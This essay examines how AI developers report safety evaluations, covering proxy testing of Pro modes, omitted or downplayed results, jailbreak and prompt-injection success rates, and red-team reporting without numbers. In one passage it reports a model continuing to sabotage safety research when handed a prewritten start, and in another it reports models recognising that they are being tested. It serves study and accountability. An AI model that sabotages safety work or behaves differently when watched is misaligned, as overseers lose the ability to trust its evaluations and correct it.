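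Safeguards can also change between testing and launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent six hours developing a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify that the final set worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI disclosed this too, so readers know that the institute's finding describes the earlier safeguards.

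### The dispute over Pro modes

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models. These are the hardest case to judge, because OpenAI has tested the underlying model and people disagree about whether running it differently calls for separate testing.

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. With what OpenAI calls "parallel test time compute", the system makes several attempts at the same problem and produces a single answer from them. Outside users generally assume that it picks the best attempt. In the earlier example, a model gets a question right three times in ten. If the system made five attempts and picked one at random, it would still score 30%. If it always picked a correct attempt when there was one, it would score about 83%, and if it did so four times in five, it would score about 67%. Readers therefore can't infer the Pro version's score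 from the ordinary model's 30%.

OpenAI has mostly treated a Pro version as a setting of an existing model. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card, because both used the same underlying model. In the GPT-5 card that August, OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary thinking model with parallel computing. It called the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version and didn't repeat most of the tests. It did run the biology tests on the Pro version, because parallel computing could raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near the company's "High" threshold for biological risk.

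There is a decent argument for this approach. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can query it many times and have another model choose the best reply, which gets fairly close to a Pro version. A developer should therefore make sure its model is safe even when a malicious user builds such a system around it. If it has, its own Pro version shouldn't add much risk.

A report on the ordinary model can stand in for one on a version designed to do better only if the developer tested the ordinary model hard enough to show what that version can do. OpenAI tried a variety of prompts and surrounding software on GPT-5.5, but it still calls the results a lower bound, as it did for o1. A lower bound for the ordinary model is a poor substitute for measuring the stronger version. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the missing o3-pro report on related grounds. Brundage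 argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. Brundage also argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the scores barely moved or because it had other launches to prepare, it should have said so.

### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

The argument resumed in March 2026 because of a mistake described in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). Mahajan and a co-author were evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests, on GPT-5.2 Thinking for comparison. Their AI agent ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost $6,000.

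GPT-5.2 Pro did much better than the authors expected. It scored about 78% on questions about scientific figures without tools, roughly the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When the authors looked for an official result to compare, they found that OpenAI's system card didn't cover the Pro version. They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for at least some sensitive biology tasks from its release on December 11, 2025 until Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, with no published safety tests of its own.

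They found the same gap for GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the ordinary version, but OpenAI published separate capability scores for the Pro version at launch, including 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.4 Pro* also lists it as a separate model that "uses more compute to think harder", priced at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens.

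Readers of the post soon pointed out that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since o3-pro, that other people had already complained about this, and that a Pro version was probably the same model with extra software around it. The authors added a prominent correction and admitted that they should have looked harder into what the Pro versions were. They also agreed that "system" would have been more accurate than "model" in their headline claim.

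Mahajan and the co-author kept their main recommendation, that outsiders should test new releases themselves when developers publish too little. The correction weakens the title but not this recommendation. They had found no public tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested it privately. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing filters would apply to it. The harm they described was mainly that outsiders knew less about how capable the best systems had become.

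### How well the ordinary model predicts the Pro version

OpenAI changed its practice slightly the following month. The GPT-5.5 card still "generally" uses the ordinary model's results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Those separate results are the best public evidence on the dispute.

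GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% on a set of biochemistry problems, and the Pro version scored 39.3%. The previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had scored 31.0%, so Pro's gain over GPT-5.5 was about five times GPT-5.5's gain over its predecessor. Neither gain came close to the 30% increase that OpenAI had set in advance as the threshold for further investigation.

The second comparison gives less support to the proxy rule. In a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which people learn mainly by doing the work, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, which OpenAI reported in a sentence under the chart with the note "not pictured". Someone who relied on the ordinary model's score would have concluded that the system was below expert level, although the strongest version on sale was slightly above it. A gap of less than two points could be chance,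 and OpenAI was already applying its safeguards for High biological capability, so the result didn't change what it had to do. A similar result near a threshold that the model hadn't yet crossed would matter much more.

OpenAI also did not test the Pro version on a set of professional hacking challenges, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them.

xAI's Grok 4.20 offers a rough comparison from another company. It runs either as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI tested some behaviour in both modes. Under jailbreak attempts by users, the single agent gave harmful answers 1% of the time and the group 2%. The group was noticeably more overconfident, with a calibration error (the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy) of 0.26 against 0.19. For the biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation tests, however, xAI reported only the single agent.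 It explained why it left the group out of an honesty test, which required instructions that interfered with those of the individual agents. It gave no such explanation for the dangerous capability tests, where extra agents seem most likely to help.

This evidence suggests that an ordinary model's results predict fairly well whether a stronger configuration will refuse harmful requests, but only weakly predict what it can do. OpenAI roughly followed this principle when it made an exception for GPT-5's biology tests. A good general rule would be to test the strongest version customers can buy whenever the ordinary model is close to a danger threshold.

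### Differences between companies

Google DeepMind reasons in the opposite direction from OpenAI, applying test results from its strongest models to weaker ones. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, uses Gemini 3 Pro's results and explains that Flash is less capable. For a live translation model, the *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, the company's most capable system at the time. An August 2026 version relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). This inference is safer than OpenAI's, because if the strongest system falls short of a threshold, the weaker ones very likely do too. Bankston's worry about specialized versions still applies.

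Google's reporting has also improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, the same month as the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on outside testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks.

Meta and the main Chinese developers are harder to compare. Critics complained in 2025 that Meta's card for Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Free Systems' index *Model Cards* has 2026 entries for three of Meta's Muse models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These developers do publish cards, but the index doesn't establish whether they did so on launch day or reported any dangerous capability tests. A model's absence from the index also doesn't show that it has no card. Gemini 3.5 Flash is missing,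 although Google published a card for it in May 2026.

Because developers can't recall downloaded weights, a late report matters most for those that release them, as many Chinese companies do.

### What should count as a release

Developers sometimes treat a launch as provisional, as Google did when it labelled the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". The label is a fair warning that the product may change or break, but it is a poor reason to delay a safety report, because a malicious user can do as much with an experimental model as with a finished one.

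Developers can report on a model while it is still a preview, as they did in other launches. Google published its test results for Gemini 3 Pro while the model was still called a preview. OpenAI, which first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, published a card for that preview and promised an updated one for general availability.

A better trigger for a safety report is the point at which people outside the developer's control can use the model. By this standard, Google did not owe the public a report on Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer of 2026, because the model was still in private testing, according to The Decoder. SpaceXAI owed one on Grok 4.5's first day because, although the model wasn't yet in its own consumer apps, the company was selling access to programmers and offering the model on every plan of the coding tool Cursor.

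A new configuration needs a different rule, because developers adjust their products constantly and nobody would read a full card for every change. Mahajan and the co-author cite OpenAI's own conduct as evidence that a Pro version is meaningfully more capable, since the company charges much more for it, lists it separately and announces it as an improvement. When a developer advertises a configuration as more capable on difficult work, it should publish dangerous capability results for that configuration or explain why existing results are enough.

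This need not take many pages. OpenAI added appendices to its GPT-6 Astra card for two later models and for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. It could do the same for Pro versions, which it still offers. The Next Web (2026) reported that paying customers would get a Pro version of Astra. Testing Pro versions costs more than testing ordinary models, but two outside researchers accidentally paid for a full run of LAB-Bench, so the cost is probably not an obstacle for OpenAI.

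## Results left out or played down in a published report

A developer can publish a safety report on time and about the right model, but still leave out or play down the results readers most need. It may run a test and never mention it, or drop a test that it reported for the previous model. It may publish scores for the model with its safeguards but not without them. It may also report a bad result in full deep in a long document but leave it out of the summary.

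### Tests that a report never mentions

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety testing that eight developers had disclosed for their leading models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had mentioned no tests for biological, chemical or hacking risks. Those three, along with Meta and xAI, had mentioned no tests of a model's ability to do AI research on its own.

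These gaps are weak evidence that anyone hid a result, since the companies may never have run the tests. Meta, however, wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with biological or chemical weapons, so results exist, but it did not disclose the scope of the tests or the methods.

Google handled a smaller omission well. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and explained that it left out two because of security concerns about internet access. That reason would apply regardless of the scores, and readers know what is missing.

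### Tests and warnings dropped since the last report

Some developers explain why they are dropping a test. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a score of 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It said it planned to drop the test for future models because the test was saturated. The decision can't have depended on the next model's score, because nobody could have known it yet.

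The same card dropped the half of a security benchmark that covers attacks by the user rather than by a third party. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the section was about third parties. That is a fair reason to leave the scores out of the section, but readers cannot learn from it whether users' attacks had become more successful.

Anthropic has also left out an earlier warning about a test it kept using. It used part of LAB-Bench, the set of biology research tests, as a "rule-out" evaluation, in which a low enough score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic wrote that it considered the test saturated and no longer valid for this purpose. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that the Claude 4 card did not mention this warning. Anthropic stated only that the new models were below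 the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic still used LAB-Bench to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Someone who read only the Claude 4 card would find a score below the threshold reassuring, although Anthropic had stopped doing so one model earlier. The omission mattered most for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic accepted that the stronger Opus 4 might be dangerous, but argued that Sonnet 4 didn't need the same protections because it remained below the thresholds. If staff deleted the warning because it weakened that argument, the omission meets the definition of selective disclosure. They may instead have repaired the test, changed their minds about it or rewritten the section from scratch. AI Lab Watch acknowledges that some unexplained choices like this one may be justified.

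Another change in the Claude 4 card is harder to excuse. Anthropic tested whether its models could break into simulated computer networks, and it called such challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed two of the three challenges. For Opus 4, Anthropic could have given the result in the same space but wrote only that performance was "generally higher" on all three, so the result was probably alarming.

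A more recent complaint concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior. Readers need that estimate to decide how far to trust the other safety scores. Anthropic had offered some evidence in June, when it reported that suppressing Mythos 5's awareness produced no dramatic change in behavior. It may have given so little in the later card because the result was unwelcome or inconclusive, or because nobody had time to run the experiment.

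### Scores with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) or with them (post-mitigation). In Anthropic's June 2026 test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5 with reduced training against harmful behavior met 67.1% of the criteria for a voter suppression campaign on simulated social media, while the fully trained version refused almost immediately. The 67.1% score indicates what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and the refusal shows how the model responds to a direct request from a malicious customer.

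In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR AI (2025) argue that developers should publish safety test results from both before and after safeguards are added. They point out that a model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer as an online service but not as a download, because users can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy. A model with weak refusals and no dangerous abilities may be safe to release today, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. Neither kind of test is enough on its own to distinguish these cases.

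They then reviewed what developers had published, mostly about models from 2024.

| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version that it did not define | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
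| Alibaba, Qwen | No | A few basic results |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No | No |

Meta's entry is unclear because Meta published only one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It reported no meaningful help to malicious actors but did not specify which version of the model it had tested. Google's omission mattered because customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made its safeguards easy to remove. The missing results therefore described a model that customers could in effect obtain. Outside evaluators rarely filled these gaps because they also mostly tested models with safeguards on.

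Bowen and colleagues tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to show what the second set of results adds. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to dangerous knowledge but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. The scores therefore give a minimum for the unprotected models' knowledge. To measure refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge the replies.

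GPT-4o and o1 answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models complied with 10 to 15%. Anyone who saw only the chemistry scores would have judged GPT-4o and o1 about equally risky.

The study was a demonstration rather than a safety assessment. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, describes the limits used to sort the models, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, as arbitrary. With 39 requests, the difference between compliance rates of 10% and 15% is about two replies, which is too small to rank the three stricter models. GPT-4o's much higher rate is unlikely to be chance. A side experiment supports using chemistry questions as a substitute, because the chemistry scores of Llama 3 models held steady after the team trained them to stop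 refusing.

Developers can object that one set of results is sometimes enough, since a model's refusals hardly matter if it can't help anyone build a weapon. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal rates still help people prepare for more capable models. That is a good reason to run the test, but a company that skips it isn't necessarily hiding anything. Most of the gaps in the table look like habit. Anthropic published the less flattering set of results, and Meta was about as vague on Llama 4 as it had been on Llama 3.1. Google's choice is more suspicious because refusals lower a model's score on dangerous tasks, but the review contains no evidence that Google had tested an unprotected version and disliked the score.

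### Simula's analysis of the Mythos 5 card

By June 2026 Anthropic was publishing both kinds of result for many tests. Its card covered two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares this card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated how much safety had worsened in some areas.

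Outsiders can't easily check several of the strongest results, which depend on Anthropic's own testing software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic acknowledges this for GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, whose largest problems exceed the limit of its public service. Outsiders can't use Fable 5 as an exact substitute for Mythos 5 either. On Terminal-Bench, a coding test, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and safeguards sent about a fifth of Fable 5's runs to an older model. These obstacles affect good and bad scores alike, so they aren't selective disclosure, but they make it harder to detect. A few results avoid the problem because another company ran the test, as the coding firm Cursor did with its own benchmark.

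Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Consistent with this, the card's section on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, refers readers to the older Mythos Preview card for Anthropic's checks on memorized answers. That card can't contain results for Mythos 5, which was released later. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid describing an unchanged method again, but the results are specific to each model, and if Anthropic ran the checks on Mythos 5, it could have reported the results in a line.

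The worsening safety results are Simula's clearest evidence that Anthropic made the model look better than it was. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a record of work in which they had supposedly begun to sabotage safety research, then checked whether they would continue. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's executive summary omits this result and describes Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. A list of findings on page 100 calls the model "somewhat more vulnerable" to this kind of manipulation, which is mild wording for a sevenfold increase over Mythos Preview. The figures are on page 130 of the 319-page card, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*.

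Simula wrote that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, but left out an important caveat. The model did this only when the testers had written the start of the sabotage themselves, and it never began sabotage in the institute's other tests. The institute cautioned that models might never encounter such prewritten records in real use, but still considered the increase noteworthy.

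Anthropic was more open about its self-harm results. It reported "some regressions" in the executive summary and said that new instructions in the Claude app had largely dealt with them. In long simulated conversations without those instructions, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, down from 70% for Mythos Preview, although the margins of error overlap. Fable 5 reached 96% with the app's instructions but only 58% without them. The lower figure is the relevant one for companies that build products on the model without adding similar instructions.

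The summary's treatment of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, is the best candidate for selective disclosure. The summary cites tests of coding and computer use, where Mythos 5 scored between its two predecessors, and highlights a record result on an outside benchmark. It omits the web browsing test, in which attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5 with the safeguards in use at the time, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The outside benchmark was also a poor one to highlight, because Anthropic's models had scored near its maximum for several releases.

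Anthropic may have considered the browsing problem solved, since its new safeguards stopped every attack in the test, but it was still only planning to deploy them. It probably would have mentioned browsing in the summary if Mythos 5 had done best there. That would make the omission selective, even though all the figures appear later in the card.

Simula treats such declines as an industry-wide pattern and found similar ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that the model scored 96.3% on OpenAI's prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and complains that OpenAI didn't describe exactly what it was measuring. Simula also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, even though it had dropped some details about contamination.

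Simula's remaining criticism concerns a safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop competing AI systems, that reduced the model's performance without users being told when it was active. Willison (2026) quotes the card's original wording, in which Anthropic said the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, but outside testers in that field couldn't have told whether a poor score came from the model or from the safeguard. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic announced in its change log that such requests would now go to an Opus model.

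Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Simula's analysis. Its change log shows that a card's summary can differ from the body by mistake. On June 25, the company corrected the executive summary's rating of alignment risk (the risk from the model's own misbehavior) from "low" to "very low". The error had made the model look riskier. When the rating did rise to "low" in the September card, Anthropic said so in the executive summary and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

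## Red-team findings reported without numbers

Anthropic left its browsing test out of the Mythos 5 summary but reported the figures later in the card. Red-team results are often missing from the whole document because no one quantified them. If a developer says how many experts attacked its model and adds that the model resisted the attacks well, readers learn far more about the testing than about the result.

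### What a red-team exercise produces

A benchmark has a fixed list of questions and an answer key, so anyone can work out the share that a model got right. Red teamers have neither, so they try something, see how the model responds and change their approach. They end up with transcripts, some tricks that worked and an opinion about how bad each one was. To turn this into a score, somebody has to decide whether an attempt is a message, a conversation or a week's work, and how harmful an answer must be to count as a success.

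These decisions can change the result a lot. Gray Swan, which runs public contests in breaking AI models, had people try to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they submitted 277 good reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from 28,367 attempts, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI grouped the reports into six types of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. Its monitor, a second model that checks answers before users see them, would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors.

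OpenAI reported 277 jailbreaks, six kinds of jailbreak, and none that got past the monitor in the sample it checked. It could truthfully have published any one of these figures alone. The last figure matters most to someone worried about ordinary users, but it doesn't apply to a thief, who could run a stolen copy of the model without the monitor.

### Effort and outcomes

The numbers of testers, hours, prompts and computer chips used in red-teaming measure effort. Outcome measures include how many attacks worked, how severe they were, how long the first success took and how many fixes still worked when retested. Readers need both, since finding nothing in a month is better evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon. But a developer can publish effort figures without revealing any results.

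The best-known figure for red-teaming effort comes from the GPT-5 card, in which OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. SC Media repeated the 5,000 hours in an article about at least three groups that claimed to have jailbroken the model. Both can be true, because the hours spent testing a model don't show how many jailbreaks are possible.

Computing time is just as hard to interpret, and the figures can be impossible to compare even between two system cards from the same company. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, it gave an estimate of 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI didn't necessarily test Astra less, because the second figure covered only part of the work and its newer automated attackers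 get more out of the same computing time.

The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic published about six exercises by outsiders.

| Exercise | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: two groups attack ChatGPT's links to email and other services | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them "notable" |
| GPT-5: Microsoft's red team | More than 70 experts, almost a million conversations | "Qualitatively safer" than o3 in two of three areas |
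| GPT-5: biologists look for jailbreaks | 19 people, about 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful weapons information |
| GPT-6 Astra: four private firms look for jailbreaks | No hours or attempts | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Claude Fable 5.1: Trajectory Labs tries to obtain working exploits | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks, with an account of how Anthropic judged them |
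| Claude Fable 5.1: Gray Swan's automated attacker seeks harmful information | 200 queries | Useful information for 2 |

The biologists' exercise shows that useful numbers take little space. Each report took them about eight hours, and OpenAI stated that its monitor would have blocked the three serious ones. Microsoft's exercise was far larger, at almost a million conversations, but OpenAI summarized it almost entirely in qualitative terms, writing that tailored attacks over several messages "may occasionally succeed". At that scale, "occasionally" could mean ten times or ten thousand. Someone must have sorted the conversations to reach that conclusion, so a rough count probably existed.

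### Wording that hides the result

According to AI Lab Watch, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned open-ended red teaming for biological and similar threats but shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests. The Future of Life Institute describes the red teaming as assessments led by experts in biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Google concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages of making such weapons. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of this. Experts who work through the stages with the model can judge it much better, so Google seems to have published the weaker evidence and withheld the stronger. It could have reported how many stages the experts attempted and in how many the model was useful, without describing the stages themselves.

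Anthropic had less excuse for describing Claude Opus 4's performance in attacks on simulated networks as "generally higher" without giving numbers, because it reported small numbers elsewhere in the same card. AI Lab Watch notes that Anthropic reported Opus 4 solving one of one easy challenge and one of three medium ones in another set of hacking challenges.

Some of the reporting on GPT-6 Astra also lacks numbers. OpenAI wrote that its own searches had found "additional jailbreaks" that got the model to help develop exploits, and that it had added mitigations. It didn't state how many jailbreaks it found, how severe they were or how often they still worked after the mitigations. It also reported that older jailbreaks had produced no qualifying exploits on a hacking benchmark. That result does test earlier fixes, but OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks it tried.

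Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs exercise, from the same month, is much more informative. The testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Of their 11 candidate breaks, Anthropic classed one as permitted use because the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers split the task into harmless-looking requests. Six of these produced no exploit, and the other four produced one only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

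Readers can disagree with Anthropic about how much those four sessions matter. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the sessions unimportant. It could have tested this prediction by giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own.

### What a denominator adds

The number of attempts matters most when none of them worked. Suppose that each attack on a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

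*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A developer that reports only that testers found no successful attacks could be describing 20 attempts or 300. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% after 20 failed attempts, compared with about 1% after 300. For large *n*, this upper bound is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts.

This arithmetic works for a fixed set of unrelated attacks, but real attackers learn, so their attempts aren't independent. An attacker might need about 50 failures to work out how a filter behaves and then succeed half the time. A test that stops after 20 attempts would record no successes, and its upper bound of 14% would be far below the attacker's later success rate. The biologists who tested GPT-5 also learned from one another by discussing their discoveries in a shared Slack channel.

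Attempts can also be so similar that they barely count as separate. According to Anthropic, 10a Labs, another of its contractors, sent over 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be below 0.05%. But if most were variations on a few dozen ideas, the exercise is closer to a few dozen attempts. A success rate per attempt also understates the danger of a universal jailbreak, which may take thousands of attempts to find and then work nearly every time.

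One remedy is to count teams instead of prompts. Four firms failed to find a qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. If each firm counts as one independent attempt, the chance that another firm like them would succeed could still be as high as 53%. The chance is probably much lower, because the testers were experienced and could see which safeguard had blocked them. But four failures can't establish that, and without the hours spent or the number of attempts, readers have little other evidence.

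Developers can also report attack success rates by the number of attempts an attacker gets. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark does this with attacks collected in its contests. Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For the older Fable 5, the rate rose from 0.6% to 6.5%. It would have reached about 8.6% if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts at a hard one add little. For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen and 0.0% when it used other tools, so the overall figure understates the risk of screen use.

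A stored collection of attacks has its own bias, because each attack worked on some earlier model. OpenAI tested its models on a stored set of prompts written by automated attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warned that the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so the gap exaggerates how much safer Astra is against an attacker who writes new prompts. It therefore also used attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counted a model as successful only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. Anthropic also cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

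### The minimum a summary should state

The invented company with the virus test could report in a short paragraph that 12 virologists spent 300 hours over two weeks trying to get usable laboratory instructions from the launch version, with every safeguard on and no special access. Nine of their 2,400 conversations, using three techniques, produced answers that counted as serious under criteria the company had written beforehand. After the company changed its filters, the same testers failed with two of the techniques in 200 more conversations each, but the third technique still works occasionally.

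The version and the safeguards matter here for the same reason as with test scores. The criteria for a successful attack need a date because people argue about them afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. A definition published before the launch would have given outsiders a standard for judging the claim.

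Developers most often leave out the results of retesting. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. This procedure is sensible, but a reader would also want to know how many of the fixes worked.

### Objections to publishing the numbers

Developers have good reason to withhold attack prompts, as they do other hazardous material, because the details can spread. They can still publish a count, which contains no instructions. The invented company's admission that one technique still works is riskier, since it might encourage people to look for that technique. A company could reasonably delay such an admission until it has a fix. OpenAI was bolder with GPT-5, disclosing that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection and that a patch was under way.

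Trivial work can also inflate counts. A developer that wants a low attack success rate can run 10,000 weak prompts, and testers who want to look productive can file the same finding many times. Grouping similar findings helps with duplicates, as when OpenAI reduced 277 reports to six groups. Weak prompts have less effect on hours per serious finding, because a program can send thousands of them in minutes.

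Severity ratings help with both problems. Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale for hacking jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of its other scores, so trivial successes would all be rated 0 however many there were.

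The rating depends on the date as well as the jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak would rate as severe if it got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Developers already turn expert judgements into numbers when it suits them. OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security compare answers from GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 about planning violent attacks, without knowing which model was which. They judged GPT-5's answers safer 65% of the time. The figure is only relative, since both models might have been safe or both dangerous, but it is more informative than an adjective. The most serious objection to reporting such figures is that expert judgement is hard to score, and a number could make a specialist's well-founded impression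 that a model is too willing to help look more precise than it is. But developers can still print the experts' comments beside the number.

Developers still have an interest in the verdict when findings are scored. Anthropic's draft scale partly addresses this by letting reviewers raise a calculated rating but never lower it, although someone still has to choose the scores used in the calculation. For the 11 candidate breaks in Fable 5.1, Anthropic published its own reading of the transcripts. If it had published severity ratings from Trajectory Labs next to its own, readers could have seen whether the people who made the attacks agreed.

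## Different testing effort behind launch claims and danger claims

A failed attack or an ordinary test score means little unless readers know how many attempts came before it. A developer has a commercial reason to allow many attempts, good tools and long reasoning when a high coding score will help sell the model. It has less reason to do so when a high score would mean the model could help someone build a weapon. Asymmetric elicitation means testing a model with full effort for its launch announcement but with less effort, fewer tools or fewer attempts when checking whether it is dangerous.

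A developer can disclose results selectively even if every score it reports is accurate and it leaves none out. It does so if it knows which settings bring out its model's best performance and uses them only on tests where it wants a high score.

Developers can give a model far more attempts when testing for launch claims than when testing for danger. For some of the science and mathematics scores it published when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic generated 256 responses to each question and had a scoring model pick the best, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. It also published single-attempt scores. AI Lab Watch wrote that year that Anthropic and OpenAI gave models only one attempt when testing whether they could do dangerous AI research.

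### What repeated attempts do to a score

The pass@k formula from the virus test, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the chance of ten straight failures is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 65%. With 29 tries, it rises to about 95%.

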